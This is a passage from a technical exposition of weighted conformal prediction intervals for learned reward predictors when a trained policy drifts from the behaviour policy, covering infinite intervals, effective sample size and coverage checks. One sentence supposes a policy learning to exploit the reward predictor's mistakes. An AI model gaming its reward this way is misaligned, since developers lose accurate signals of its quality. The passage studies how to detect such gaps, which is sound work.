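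Suppose instead that the predictor's error on that one episode had been 0.04. Adding up the weights from the largest error down gives running totals of 4.4% at infinity, 4.9% at 0.19, 6.4% at 0.15 and 10.8% at 0.13. Now q is 0.13, and the interval runs from 0.47 to 0.73. A single grade has changed the width by a factor of 2.6. The same change moves the half-width of an unweighted interval only from 0.19 to 0.15.

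In general, q is at least as large as the error of any calibration episode that holds more than α of the total weight. Here, the episode with eight first actions and both episodes with seven each hold more than that. The half-width is therefore at least the largest of these three errors, and the other 17 grades can only make it larger.

*Conformal prediction with localization* (2019) points out that a few very heavy samples can determine the interval even for a test case that is nothing like them. In this example, a test episode with no first actions also gets a half-width of 0.34, which comes from an episode with eight. The paper's remedy limits the influence of extreme weights. In a simulation with 500 samples, it gave steadier intervals where ordinary weighting was volatile, but it could also make them wider and more often infinite.

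Leaving the heavy episode out would be a mistake, because it is the best evidence in the sample about the current policy, which takes exactly eight first actions in 28% of its episodes. But it is only one episode, and the expert's grade for it may reflect bad luck or carelessness.

### How many labels would make the intervals finite

Policy ratios average 1 over the behaviour policy's episodes, so the weights of n calibration episodes sum to n on average. A finite 90% interval therefore requires about nine calibration episodes for every unit of the test episode's weight.

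| First actions in the test episode | Weight | Share of the current policy's episodes | Labels needed for a finite 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.14 | 25.0% | 20 |
| 8 | 6.41 | 28.2% | 58 |
| 9 | 19.2 | 18.8% | 173 |
| 10 | 57.7 | 5.6% | 519 |

*OSReward* required 47 minutes per label. At that rate, 58 labels take about 45 hours and 519 take about 400 hours. With only the minimum number of labels, the half-width is again the largest calibration error.

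The counts are only a guide, because total weight varies a lot from sample to sample. According to the table, 20 labels should be enough for a test episode with seven first actions, but the 20 episodes above are not enough because their total weight is 15.3 instead of 20. This shortfall is typical because episodes with nine or ten first actions supply 24% of the average weight, but 81% of samples of 20 contain none of them. Those samples have an average total weight of 15.3.

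If the developer labels one more episode and it happens to have nine first actions, the total weight rises to 34.5 and the cut-off to 3.8. Test episodes with seven first actions now get finite intervals, and the proportion of infinite ones falls from 78% to 53%. However, the new episode has more than half of the total weight used to compute each finite interval, so the half-width of every finite interval is at least as large as that episode's error.

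A randomised version of the algorithm gives fewer infinite intervals without any new labels. The standard algorithm returns an infinite interval for a test episode with seven first actions, because the episode holds 12.2% of the total weight, slightly more than the permitted 10%. In *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift*, Li (2026) proves that a randomised rule has coverage of exactly 1 − α. The rule draws a random number U between 0 and 1 for each test episode, and the interval is infinite only if U times the episode's share of the weight is above α. This happens in 18% of draws for an episode with seven first actions and in 87% for one with ten. Across the current policy's episodes, the proportion of infinite intervals falls from 78% to 43%.

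The exact coverage is an average over the random draws, though, which limits its usefulness. As Pournaderi notes, a rule that returns an empty set with probability α and every possible value otherwise also has coverage of exactly 1 − α. Li's rule can give two identical test episodes very different intervals, and it sometimes gives an episode with ten first actions a finite interval although the calibration sample contains nothing like it. The standard algorithm's infinite interval is more useful for deciding whether to trust a particular predicted reward, because it shows that the calibration sample has too little comparable data.

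### Infinite intervals for a bounded reward

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an infinite interval becomes the interval from 0 to 1. For proofs graded 0, 0.5 or 1, it includes all three grades. It is certain to contain the true reward, but the developer already knew this range before training a predictor.

Knowing the reward's bounds can make an infinite interval finite, but not more informative. The error on a predicted reward of 0.60 cannot exceed 0.60, so a developer could place the test episode's share of the weight at 0.60 instead of at infinity. An interval that would have been infinite would then run from 0 to 1.20, which still includes every permitted reward.

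An infinite interval and a wide finite one may look alike when the reward is bounded, but they call for different responses. If the interval is wide because of large errors on heavily weighted calibration episodes, the predictor is unreliable on the kind of episode the current policy produces, and better training might narrow the interval. If the interval is infinite, the labelled episodes carry too little weight to support any conclusion about the test episode. The predictor may be excellent there, but improving it will not change the interval. With the 20 episodes above, a perfect predictor would give intervals of width 0 for 22% of the current policy's episodes and width 1 for the other 78%. The average width would be 0.78, but a developer who averaged only the finite intervals would report zero.

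Infinite intervals also affect training if the policy's updates depend on the intervals. Giving less weight to wide intervals, as Pan and colleagues proposed, would here base the updates mainly on episodes with six or fewer first actions, which the current policy has been moving away from. Another cautious approach is to use the lower end of each episode's interval as its reward. Every episode with seven or more first actions would then get a reward of 0, and training would push the policy back towards the behaviour policy. This might be acceptable as a way to restrain a policy that has moved too far, but the reward would no longer reflect the quality of those episodes.

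### Dropping the mass at infinity

Some implementations divide the calibration weights by their sum S and leave out the test episode's weight. The quantile is then finite whenever at least one calibration weight is positive, and the same q applies to all test episodes. *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (Choi, 2026) uses this version to compare interval lengths because the exact method may give an unbounded interval in its setting.

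With the 20 episodes above, the shortcut gives q = 0.34 for every test episode. Those with nine or ten first actions get the same half-width as the rest, although no calibration episode has more than eight. The developer cannot see from the output that the full algorithm would have made 78% of these intervals infinite.

The coverage guarantee is lost as well. With ten equally weighted episodes, leaving out the infinity already reduced the average coverage of 90% intervals to 82%. Unequal weights can make the shortfall larger. Suppose the predictor is exactly right on episodes with up to eight first actions and off by 0.5 on those with nine or ten. In 81% of calibration samples of size 20, no episode has nine or ten first actions, so all the errors are zero and the shortcut gives intervals of zero width. These intervals miss the 24% of test episodes with nine or ten first actions and cover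 the other 76%. The other 19% of samples contain at least one such episode, which always holds more than 10% of the weight, so q is 0.5 and the intervals cover every test episode. Average coverage is 0.81 × 76% + 19%, or about 80%.

The full algorithm covers every test episode in this case. When no calibration episode has nine or ten first actions, a test episode with that many always carries more than a ninth of the total weight, so its interval is infinite. Intervals are infinite exactly where the labels give no information about the predictor's errors.

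Choi proves that leaving out the test weight raises the probability of a miss by at most the expected value of the largest share held by any single episode, including the test episode. This limit is small when all the shares are small. For the 20 episodes above, however, the largest share averages 41% over the current policy's episodes. If that is typical of such samples, the limit guarantees coverage of only about 49%.

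The shortcut does much less harm when there are many labels. Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, proves that the two versions' realised coverages converge as the calibration sample grows, with a gap that shrinks faster than 1/√n. The proof requires the squared weights to have a finite average and the errors to have a continuous distribution. Because the result is about large samples, it offers little protection to a developer with 20 labels. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (2026) accordingly calls the shortcut "only asymptotically exact" and keeps the mass at infinity in its own procedure. The statistical software *svylearn* (2026) also keeps it, and its documentation warns that the intervals can be infinite.

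Both versions appear in practice, so a developer using someone else's program should find out which one it implements. A simple check is to enter a test episode with an enormous weight. The full algorithm must return an infinite interval, so a program that returns a finite one has left out the test weight.

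## Counting how many labelled episodes still matter

In the ten-step example, 78% of the 90% intervals were infinite with 20 labelled episodes, although nine are enough for finite intervals when the policy has not changed. The effective sample size measures this loss. It is the number of equally weighted episodes that would give about the same precision as the weighted ones.

### The sample formula

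To find q, the algorithm has to estimate what share of the current policy's episodes have errors up to some value c. It adds up the weights of the calibration episodes with errors up to c and divides by the total weight. If the errors are unrelated to the weights, every episode contributes a term with the same variance σ², and the variance of the estimate is σ² × Σw²/(Σw)². A plain average over m episodes has variance σ²/m. The two variances are equal when

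m = (Σw)²/Σw².

The formula gives n when all n weights are equal, and 1 when one episode has all the weight. The weights of the 20 episodes add up to 15.3 and their squares add up to 52.6, so the effective sample size is about 4.5. The episode with eight first actions accounts for 41 of the 52.6.

Pournaderi credits the formula to the statistician Leslie Kish, who used it in 1965 for surveys, where researchers weight respondents to make a sample resemble the population. The formula was derived differently in importance sampling, which estimates an average under one distribution from samples of another. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) reconstruct that derivation in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* from a 1992 report by Kong. Kong compared the variance of the weighted average with that of a plain average of n samples from the target distribution, and arrived at n/(1 + Var w), where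 Var w is the variance of the weights. Estimating Var w from the sample gives Kish's formula.

Kong's derivation uses two approximations and drops a remainder. The remainder is large when the samples with the largest weights are also those where the averaged quantity is far from its mean. For a reward predictor, this happens if the heavily weighted episodes are the ones with large errors.

### How the loss grows with episode length

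Policy ratios average 1 over the behaviour policy's episodes, so their variance is the mean squared ratio minus 1. This variance is the chi-square divergence, χ², so Kong's approximation is n/(1 + χ²), which Pournaderi calls the population effective sample size. It depends only on n and the two policies, while the sample formula also depends on which episodes the developer drew.

An episode's weight is a product of one ratio per step, so its square is a product of squared ratios. In the ten-step example, the ratio at each step is 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability under the behaviour policy, and the steps are independent. The mean squared ratio for one step is

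0.5 × 1.5² + 0.5 × 0.5² = 1.25.

The mean of a product of independent terms is the product of their means, so 1 + χ² = 1.25^H for an episode of H steps, and this value roughly doubles with every three additional steps.

| Steps | 1 + χ² | Population effective sample size of 20 labels | Labels needed for an effective sample size of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.3 | 2.1 | 84 |
| 20 | 87 | 0.23 | 781 |
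| 40 | 7,523 | 0.003 | about 67,700 |

In most environments the steps are not independent, because the action probabilities depend on the state. The growth is still exponential if the policies differ enough that the mean squared ratio is at least 1 + c in every state, for some c > 0. Averaging over the last action first, with the rest of the episode fixed, gives a factor of at least 1 + c. Repeating this for each earlier step gives 1 + χ² ≥ (1 + c)^H. Even a small c matters for language models, because their responses have many steps. If the mean squared ratio were 1.01 per token, 1 + χ² would be about 21,000 for a response of 1,000 tokens.

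### Where the average weight comes from

The weights average 1 at any episode length, but as episodes get longer, this average depends on rarer episodes. In a typical 40-step episode, the behaviour policy takes the first action 20 times, which gives a weight of 0.003. Episodes that take the first action 30 or more times contribute 58% of the average weight, but the behaviour policy produces only about one in 900. A sample of 20 episodes has a 2% chance of containing at least one.

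The mean squared weight depends even more on rare episodes. With ten steps, episodes that take the first action nine or ten times make up 1% of the behaviour policy's output but account for 74% of the mean squared weight. Since 81% of samples of 20 contain no such episode, a sample usually underestimates χ² and overestimates the effective sample size. The 20 episodes above are typical, with an effective sample size of 4.5 by the sample formula and 2.1 by the population formula.

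The current policy's test episodes give a better estimate, and they are plentiful because they need no labels. The mean of w² under the behaviour policy equals the mean of w under the current policy, so 1 + χ² is also the mean weight of the test episodes. In the ten-step example, 1,000 test episodes estimate it with a standard error of about 5%. At 40 steps, 10,000 test episodes give a standard error of about 10%, and matching that would take tens of billions of episodes from the behaviour policy. This method requires the weights to be true policy ratios, because an unknown constant factor in the weights would multiply the estimate too.

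The average weight of a test episode is also 1 + χ², which connects this quantity to infinite intervals. A finite 90% interval needs about nine labels for every unit of the test episode's weight, so a test episode of average weight needs about 9 × (1 + χ²) labels (last column of the table). The minimum of nine labels without weighting therefore becomes a minimum effective sample size of nine.

### The count based on KL divergence

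At 40 steps, the mean weight of a test episode is 1 + χ² = 7,523. Test episodes most commonly have 30 first actions under the current policy, and the weight of such an episode is only 187. The mean is much higher because of a few episodes with very large weights. Episodes with 35 or more first actions make up 4% of the current policy's output but contribute 79% of the mean.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, derive a sample size that depends on the typical weight instead. They show that importance sampling needs about exp(KL) samples, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log w over the current policy's episodes. This holds if the log-weights of those episodes stay close to their average. With far fewer samples, the average weight in the sample is usually well below 1, although its expected value is 1. They prove a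 similar result for weighted averages that divide by the total weight, as conformal prediction does.

One of their examples has the same form as this one. Each step contributes

0.75 × log 1.5 + 0.25 × log 0.5 = 0.131

to the KL divergence, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. So exp(KL) is 3.7 at 10 steps, 14 at 20 steps and 187 at 40 steps, far below the values of 1 + χ².

Both exp(KL) and 1 + χ² are averages of the same weights over the current policy's episodes. The first is the geometric mean and the second is the arithmetic mean, so exp(KL) is never larger than 1 + χ². When the policies differ only slightly at each step, exp(KL) is close to the square root of 1 + χ². In the language-model case above, exp(KL) would be about 150, compared with 21,000 for 1 + χ².

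The right count depends on which kind of error matters. A developer who wants a small mean squared error has to allow for the rare samples that contain an enormous weight, and χ² measures their effect. Requiring a small error only in most samples is less strict, and exp(KL) can be enough. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) points out that the KL count remains useful even when χ² is infinite and the mean squared error is infinite at every sample size.

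However, the KL count is too low for a 90% interval. The interval depends on how often the error exceeds some threshold, which happens in about 10% of the current policy's episodes, and estimating the probability of such an event with small relative error takes more samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the KL divergence must then be computed for only the current policy's episodes in which the event occurs. If large errors are unrelated to the weights, this adds log 10 to the KL divergence and multiplies the count by ten, to 37 labels at 10 steps and about 1,900 at 40. The rule for infinite intervals gives nearly the same number, since a test episode of typical weight needs labelled episodes whose weights total nine times its own.

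Even so, exp(KL) is only a rough guide. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) notes that this simple threshold comes from the abstract of Chatterjee and Diaconis's paper, and that their theorems are more precise. The theorems include the spread of the log-weights, which has a standard deviation of 3.0 nats at 40 steps. One standard deviation in either direction changes the threshold by a factor of 20, giving a range of 9 to 3,800 samples. The upper bound is even looser, since one of its two terms falls to 0.1 only when the sample is 10,000 times larger than exp(KL). Chatterjee and Diaconis say they did not try to find the best error bounds.

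### How far realised coverage can stray

The marginal guarantee holds however small the effective sample size is, but realised coverage varies more when it is small. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (Pournaderi and Xiang, 2024) compared ordinary intervals without a shift to weighted intervals under an artificial shift, on four public datasets. Realised coverage was spread more widely on both sides of its 80% target with weighting.

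Their bound on the shortfall grows with B, the largest possible weight, which is 57.7 in the ten-step example. To be 90% sure that 90% intervals have a realised coverage of at least 80%, the developer would need about 2.5 million labels for one term of the bound alone, and another term contains a constant of unknown size.

*Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration* (Isaev, Conrad and colleagues, 2026) replaces B with 1 + χ² in the leading term for predictors that output a lower and an upper quantile. Realised coverage then misses its target by an amount of order √((1 + χ²)/n). The paper measures coverage error separately for each input, so too much coverage on some episodes cannot cancel out too little on others. The result requires strong assumptions: known weights with a known maximum, accurate estimates of the two quantiles, and labels with a continuous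 distribution that has enough probability near those quantiles. Proofs graded 0, 0.5 or 1 do not meet the last condition because their labels are discrete.

Pournaderi proves a bound of the same order for overall realised coverage. The weights must be known and bounded, and the errors must have a continuous distribution, but the predictor need not be accurate. Stepwise grades can still give continuously distributed errors if the predicted scores vary continuously. The bound has large constants, so the ten-step example needs about 110,000 labels to ensure, with 90% confidence, that realised coverage is within ten percentage points of its target.

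Better proofs can improve the constants but not the rate. Isaev and colleagues show this with a problem in which the behaviour policy produces one kind of input with probability 1/(1 + χ²) and every other input has weight zero. On average, n labels contain n/(1 + χ²) relevant ones, and the rest provide no information for choosing the threshold. The expected coverage error of the best possible rule lies between two constant multiples of √((1 + χ²)/n), and weighted conformal prediction achieves the upper bound.

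The two multiples are far apart. With the χ² of the ten-step example and a 90% target, the lower bound applies only with 233 or more labels. At 233 labels, the error is at least 0.6 percentage points by the lower bound and at most 30 by the upper bound. The result establishes how the error scales with χ² and n, but the gap between the bounds is too wide for a developer to predict the error from them.

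*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) extends the lower bound from a specially constructed shift to any shift with bounded weights, once n is large enough. For every rule that sets a single threshold, there is a distribution of errors on which realised coverage has at least a one-in-four chance of being off by a multiple of √((1 + χ²)α(1 − α)/n). The theorem doesn't describe how a rule performs on easier distributions. It also treats the score and the weights as fixed, so a developer can still gain by changing what the weights depend on, as Pournaderi's feature-reduction method does.

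### When the large errors fall on heavy episodes

Two policies with the same χ² can leave very different uncertainty, because the precision also depends on where the predictor makes its large errors. *Sharp training-conditional coverage* gives the exact large-sample variance. As n grows, √n times the error in realised coverage approaches a normal distribution with variance

α²(1 + χ²) + (1 − 2α)T.

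T is the average, over the current policy's episodes, of a quantity that equals w when the episode's error is above the true 1 − α quantile and zero otherwise. If large errors are unrelated to the weights, T is α(1 + χ²), the variance simplifies to α(1 − α)(1 + χ²), and Kish's effective sample size is correct. If large errors tend to occur on episodes with large weights, T is larger and the effective sample size is smaller. Including T restores the remainder that Kong dropped.

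For 90% intervals in the ten-step example, the formula gives the following values.

| Episodes with the largest 10% of errors | Variance | Unweighted labels equivalent to 200 weighted ones |
|---|---|---|
| The lightest | 0.12 | 153 |
| Unrelated to weight | 0.84 | 21 |
| The heaviest | 3.36 | 5 |

The effective sample size is the same in all three rows. If the policy has learned to exploit the predictor's mistakes, the episodes with large weights have inflated scores, so the result is likely to be closer to the last row than the first. The figures come from a large-sample formula, and 200 labels are too few for it to be accurate here. A sample of that size has an 82% chance of containing no episode with ten first actions.

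Pournaderi confirmed the effect in a simulation of three milder shifts, all with 1 + χ² equal to 2.29, using 20,000 calibration samples of 2,000 points each. For 90% intervals, the variance was 0.245 when the weight fell on large errors (the formula predicted 0.246), 0.205 when it was unrelated to them (predicted 0.206) and 0.114 when it fell on small ones (predicted 0.114).

*Sharp training-conditional coverage* also derives a finite-sample guarantee from the worst alignment. The proof assumes known weights with a maximum of B, but B now appears only in a minor term. The main term depends on χ² and on the average weight of the heaviest tenth of the current policy's episodes, or the heaviest fraction α in general. Using this average helps most when the shift affects a smaller share of episodes than the interval is allowed to miss. In the paper's example, a subgroup grows from 0.05% of the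 old population to 1% of the new one. The largest weight is 21, but the average over the heaviest 5% is 5.2.

In the ten-step example, that average is 41, not far below the maximum of 57.7. The bound requires about 2,350 labels for 90% confidence that realised coverage is at least 80%. This is about a thousandth of the number the 2024 bound required, but 19 labels would be enough if the policy did not change.

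### When χ² is infinite

The bounds above assume that the weights can't exceed some fixed value, but the normal limit doesn't require this. Pournaderi proves that it holds whenever χ² is finite and the errors have a continuous distribution. If χ² is infinite, the precision of the estimated share of errors below a threshold no longer grows in proportion to √n.

χ² is finite if episodes have a fixed number of steps, the set of actions is finite, and the behaviour policy gives every action a positive probability. If episode lengths are random, χ² can be infinite. Suppose the episodes in the example end with a fixed probability after each step, whatever the agent does. Each further step multiplies the mean squared weight by 1.25. If the chance of continuing is 0.8 or more, long episodes do not become rare fast enough to offset this growth, and χ² is infinite. At 0.8, the average episode lasts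 only five steps. Any limit on episode length makes χ² finite again, though it may still be very large.

Precision then improves at a rate that depends on how quickly large weights become rare. If the probability of a weight above t falls in proportion to t^(−p), with p between 1 and 2, the coverage error shrinks like n^(−(1 − 1/p)). This result also requires that, among the very heaviest episodes, an episode's weight is independent of its error. In the example, with an average length of ten steps, p is about 1.56, so halving the coverage error takes about seven times as many labels instead of the usual four. In a simulation with p = 1.5, Pournaderi measured an exponent of −0.36, which is close to the predicted −0.33 and far from the usual −0.5.

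The limiting distribution is also not normal, because one calibration episode can have enough weight to move the threshold by itself. The intervals become too narrow if that episode has a small error and too wide if it has a large one. A safety margin based on the sample variance of the weights is therefore invalid.

### Where the sample formula misleads

The sample formula cannot give a value below 1, even when the labels are almost worthless. For 20 episodes of 40 steps, spread as evenly as possible over the behaviour policy's distribution, the formula gives 2.1, while the population value is 0.003. Elvira and colleagues consider it a major defect that the formula cannot detect when a weighted average has infinite variance. They also point out that resampling the episodes in proportion to their weights raises the result to n. Resampling only copies the heavily weighted episodes and adds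 no labels.

The effective sample size computed from a sample can be high just because the sample contains no episodes with large weights. If the behaviour policy takes the shortcut once in 1,000 episodes, a sample of 30 will probably not include it. All 30 weights are then equal and the sample formula gives 30, whereas the population value is 0.12 if the current policy takes the shortcut half the time.

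The formula can give a lower effective sample size even when the sample improves. Adding one episode with nine first actions to the 20 episodes reduced the share of infinite intervals but lowered the effective sample size from 4.5 to 2.8, because the new episode has more weight than the other 20 combined.

Estimated variances have a similar problem. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that a developer who stops sampling once the estimated variance is small will probably stop by a sample size that does not depend on how different the two distributions are. Their proof covers the plain weighted average. They suspect, but have not proved, that versions divided by the total weight may have the same flaw.

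Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest using the largest normalised weight instead, which is the largest weight divided by the sum of the weights. Its reciprocal is another measure of effective sample size (*A Survey of Monte Carlo Methods for Parameter Estimation*, 2021). For the 20 episodes, the largest share is 42% and its reciprocal is 2.4. They propose averaging this share over many simulated samples and treating an average below a threshold such as 1% as a sign that the sample is large enough. They prove that the average share must be small whenever importance sampling is accurate, but a small average share doesn't guarantee accuracy. In their counterexample, as with the shortcut, a rarely sampled outcome holds half of the target distribution.

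### Which numbers to report together

A missing heavy episode shows up in the test weights, but the sample formula and the largest normalised weight both leave those out. A developer should therefore report the share of infinite intervals, which does depend on them, along with the effective sample size and the largest normalised weight. The table gives all three for the samples discussed so far, with the population effective sample size for comparison.

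| Calibration sample | Effective sample size, sample formula | Effective sample size, population formula | Largest normalised weight | Infinite 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 episodes of 10 steps | 4.5 | 2.1 | 42% | 78% |
| The same, plus one with nine first actions | 2.8 | 2.3 | 56% | 53% |
| 20 episodes of 40 steps | 2.1 | 0.003 | 66% | 97% |
| 30 episodes without the shortcut | 30 | 0.12 | 3% | 50% |

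In the last row, only the population formula and the infinite intervals reveal the problem. The share of infinite intervals is not enough either. In the second row that share improves, but one episode now holds 56% of the weight, so the width of every finite interval depends on a single grade.

The population value is the more reliable of the two effective sample sizes, and the developer can estimate it by dividing n by the average weight of the test episodes. If this estimate is far below the sample value, the calibration sample has probably missed the episodes with the largest weights. The developer can compute all of these numbers before the expert grades anything.

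## Checking coverage when many intervals are infinite

Once the expert has graded some of the current policy's episodes, the developer can check how often the intervals contain the true reward. Suppose the expert grades 50 randomly chosen episodes, and 45 of the 90% intervals contain the grade. This matches the 90% target, but if 78% of the intervals are infinite, as in the ten-step example with 20 calibration episodes, about 39 of the 45 successes are infinite intervals, which contain any grade. Only 6 of the 11 finite intervals, or 55%, contain the grade.

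### A bound for the finite intervals

Ying and colleagues split overall coverage into two parts. Let F be the probability that an interval is finite, and C the probability that a finite interval contains the true reward. Infinite intervals always contain it, so

overall coverage = (1 − F) + F × C.

The theorem of Tibshirani and colleagues makes this at least 1 − α, which means that F × (1 − C) is at most α. Dividing by F gives

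C ≥ 1 − α/F.

The guarantee allows misses on a share α of all test episodes, and every miss falls on a finite interval. With F = 22% and α = 10%, C can be as low as 55%. If F is no larger than α, the lower bound on C is zero or negative, and every finite interval could miss. A finite interval wide enough to include every permitted grade also cannot miss, so for bounded rewards the developer should count such intervals with the infinite ones.

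Like marginal coverage, F is an average over both calibration samples and test episodes. In the ten-step example, about 58% of calibration samples of size 20 give finite intervals to 22% of the current policy's episodes. Another 37% have enough total weight to also give finite intervals to episodes with seven first actions, which raises the share to 47%. The average over all samples is about 32%, so the bound is 69%. This bound applies to average coverage, and coverage for a single calibration sample can be lower.

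Lowering the miscoverage level α helps little, because it makes more intervals infinite. With the 20 calibration episodes, a test episode with six first actions has 4.4% of the total weight, and this share is the smallest α that gives it a finite interval, as *Conformal Sensitivity Analysis for Individual Treatment Effects* (2021) points out. Setting α just above 4.4% keeps 22% of the intervals finite and raises the bound from 55% to 80%, taking this sample's finite share as F. Any lower α makes the intervals for episodes with six first actions infinite, which leaves at most 8% of the intervals finite, and the bound never gets appreciably above 80%.

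### How far coverage falls in practice

In the simulations of Ying and colleagues with 10, 50 and 100 calibration points, overall coverage stayed above 90% only because infinite intervals became more common. Over 10,000 repetitions, coverage among the finite intervals fell below 90%, and it fell furthest for the smallest samples. The input was a single number, and the label was an S-shaped function of it plus a little noise. Test inputs were normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. Calibration inputs had the same standard deviation, but their mean varied from 0 to 6.

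For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, 1 + χ² equals exp(shift²/variance), which is 2.7 at a shift of 3 and 55 at a shift of 6. At the largest shift, 100 calibration points have a population effective sample size of 1.8, and 10 points have 0.18.

The paper also reports a related experiment with 100 calibration points and 5,000 repetitions, in which the calibration inputs had a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 1 or 2. The first two rows of the table below give the exact figures from this experiment.

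The other rows come from real data. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested weighted 95% intervals on seven engineering datasets. Under the milder of their two shifts, where the old and new data overlap, four datasets had an effective sample size above 120, and at most 1% of their intervals were infinite. The table shows the other three, where the effective sample size was 38 for concrete strength, 12 for the heating load of buildings and 7 for the resistance of yacht hulls.

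| Data | Target | Infinite intervals | Coverage among finite intervals | Lower bound, 1 − α/F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, standard deviation 2 | 90% | 27% | 88.4% | 86% |
| Simulation, standard deviation 1 | 90% | 59% | 87.5% | 76% |
| Concrete | 95% | 26% | 95% | 93% |
| Heating load | 95% | 54% | 94% | 89% |
| Yacht hulls | 95% | 76% | 90% | 79% |

Coverage among finite intervals was below target in four of the five rows, but well above the bound wherever most intervals were infinite. The bound assumes that the method misses as often as its target allows, but in the second row it missed only 5.2% of all test points. The engineering results used estimated weights, which weakens the guarantee somewhat, but estimation did not cause the infinite intervals. When Lawal and colleagues repeated the test with exact weights on six datasets, 28% of the intervals were infinite, compared with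 26% with estimated weights.

In their harshest test on concrete data, they calibrated on samples up to 28 days old and predicted the strength of older ones. The calibration data contain no samples that old, so exact weights would make every interval infinite. With estimated weights, 3% of the intervals were finite, about eight per run, and only 67% of those contained the true strength.

High coverage among finite intervals is not always a good sign either. Ying and colleagues repeated their simulations with a predictor trained on noisier labels. In one simulation, coverage among finite intervals rose because the worse predictor made larger errors, which widened the intervals.

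### The airfoil experiment

Weighting works much better with plenty of labels and a moderate shift. In the airfoil experiment of Tibshirani and colleagues, it raised average coverage under the shift from 82.2% to 90.8%, close to the 90.2% that unweighted intervals achieved without a shift. Each of the 5,000 random splits used a quarter of the 1,503 measurements to fit a linear regression, a quarter (about 375) for calibration and half for testing. But weighted coverage varied more across splits than unweighted coverage had without the shift.

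To explain the extra variation, Tibshirani and colleagues reran the unweighted method on the original test points, with the calibration sample in each split cut to the effective sample size. Coverage then varied almost exactly as much as it had with weighting under the shift. They concluded that the smaller effective sample size fully explains the extra variation. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) gives a similar rule of thumb for realised coverage. The match is not guaranteed, though, because the variation also depends on whether the large errors fall on points with large or small weights, as Pournaderi showed.

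The weighted intervals were also longer than the unweighted ones with the same effective sample size. Tibshirani and colleagues attribute this to the regression, which they had fitted to the old distribution and not adjusted for the shift. Weighting corrects the interval but doesn't improve the prediction at its centre.

### Training only on episodes with finite intervals

A developer might train the policy only on episodes with finite intervals. Like giving less weight to wide intervals, this favours the episodes that most resemble the behaviour policy's. With the 20 calibration episodes, only episodes with six or fewer first actions have finite intervals. These make up 83% of the behaviour policy's episodes but 22% of the current policy's.

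The 90% guarantee does not hold for this selection. Suppose two policies differ only in their opening action. The behaviour policy opens with A in 90% of episodes and with B in 10%, while the current policy opens with A in 20% and with B in 80%. An A episode then has weight 0.2/0.9 = 0.22, and a B episode has weight 0.8/0.1 = 8. A calibration sample of 45 A episodes and 5 B episodes has a total weight of 10 + 40 = 50. Every B test episode gets an infinite interval because its weight of 8 is more than a ninth of this total, while every A test episode gets a finite one.

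Suppose the predictor is nearly perfect on B episodes and makes larger errors on A episodes. For an A test episode, the calibration episodes with errors up to q must have a combined weight of at least 0.9 × 50.22 = 45.2. The B episodes supply 40, and it takes 24 A episodes to supply the rest, so q is the 24th smallest of the 45 A errors. The test episode's error is equally likely to take any of 46 ranks, so the interval contains the true reward with probability 24/46, or 52%. Overall coverage is still 80% + 20% × 52%, or about 90%.

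If the predictor is worse on B episodes instead, q is at least as large as the smallest B error, so the finite intervals are wide and nearly always contain the true reward. This is the more likely case when the predictor's training labels came from the behaviour policy. The developer still has no information about B episodes, which are most of what the current policy produces.

One remedy is to choose the population before seeing the calibration sample. If the developer chooses to score only A episodes, every B episode gets weight zero and the 45 A episodes get equal weights. Then q is the 42nd smallest error, and coverage on A episodes is 42/46, or 91%. *Uncertainty Quantification for Topological Treatment Effects* (2026) uses the same idea for medical treatments. It defines a target population in which both treatments are reasonably likely, and proves coverage for that population only.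 It also warns that the intervals can still be infinite when the sample is small.

This happens in the ten-step example. If the developer restricts scoring to episodes with six or fewer first actions, the three heaviest calibration episodes, which hold 70% of the total weight, are excluded. The remaining weight is 4.6, so the cut-off is 0.52, and test episodes with six first actions now get infinite intervals. Finite intervals for these episodes would require about 29 calibration labels instead of 20. Their intervals were finite before only because the sample contained heavy episodes from outside the selected group.

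Other selection rules raise the same problem. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) adapts conformal prediction so that coverage holds for the selected cases, including cases selected by the properties of a preliminary interval. *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (2024) gives a method for controlling the error rate among reported intervals when analysts report only those below a certain length.

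Coverage can fall when a developer with calibration episodes from several earlier policies computes one interval from each set and keeps the shortest. Ying and colleagues tested this with two calibration groups that both overlapped well with the test data, and coverage fell to 86.6%. With two to ten groups and five weakly correlated inputs, it fell to 75.4%.

### A checking procedure

1. Compute the share of infinite intervals on a large set of unlabelled test episodes, and use the finite share to estimate the bound 1 − α/F. Repeat this with fresh unlabelled episodes from the behaviour policy in place of the calibration episodes, to see how much the share depends on the sample.
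2. Leave out each calibration episode in turn and build its interval from the others. Among the episodes with finite intervals, add up the weights of those whose interval contains the grade, and divide by the total weight of the group. This estimates coverage among finite intervals without new labels.
3. Resample the calibration episodes with replacement many times, and record how much the half-widths change.
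4. Have the expert grade a random selection of the current policy's episodes that have finite intervals, and count the misses. Grading episodes with infinite intervals would not test coverage.
5. Report the widths of the finite intervals next to the share of infinite ones. A median width over all intervals is not enough, because it stays finite until half of them are infinite.

With the 20 calibration episodes, step 2 gives finite intervals for the 17 lightest, and all 17 contain the grade. This result depends on the heaviest episode, whose error of 0.34 sets the half-width of all 17 intervals. If that error had been 0.04, three of the intervals would have missed the grade, and the coverage estimate would have been 78% instead of 100%.

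Step 3 shows this dependence. The heaviest episode appears in 64% of resamples, and in those the half-width for a test episode with six first actions is 0.34. In the other 36%, it is either at most 0.19 or infinite. The resamples still understate the uncertainty because they cannot include episodes with nine or ten first actions, which the original sample lacks.

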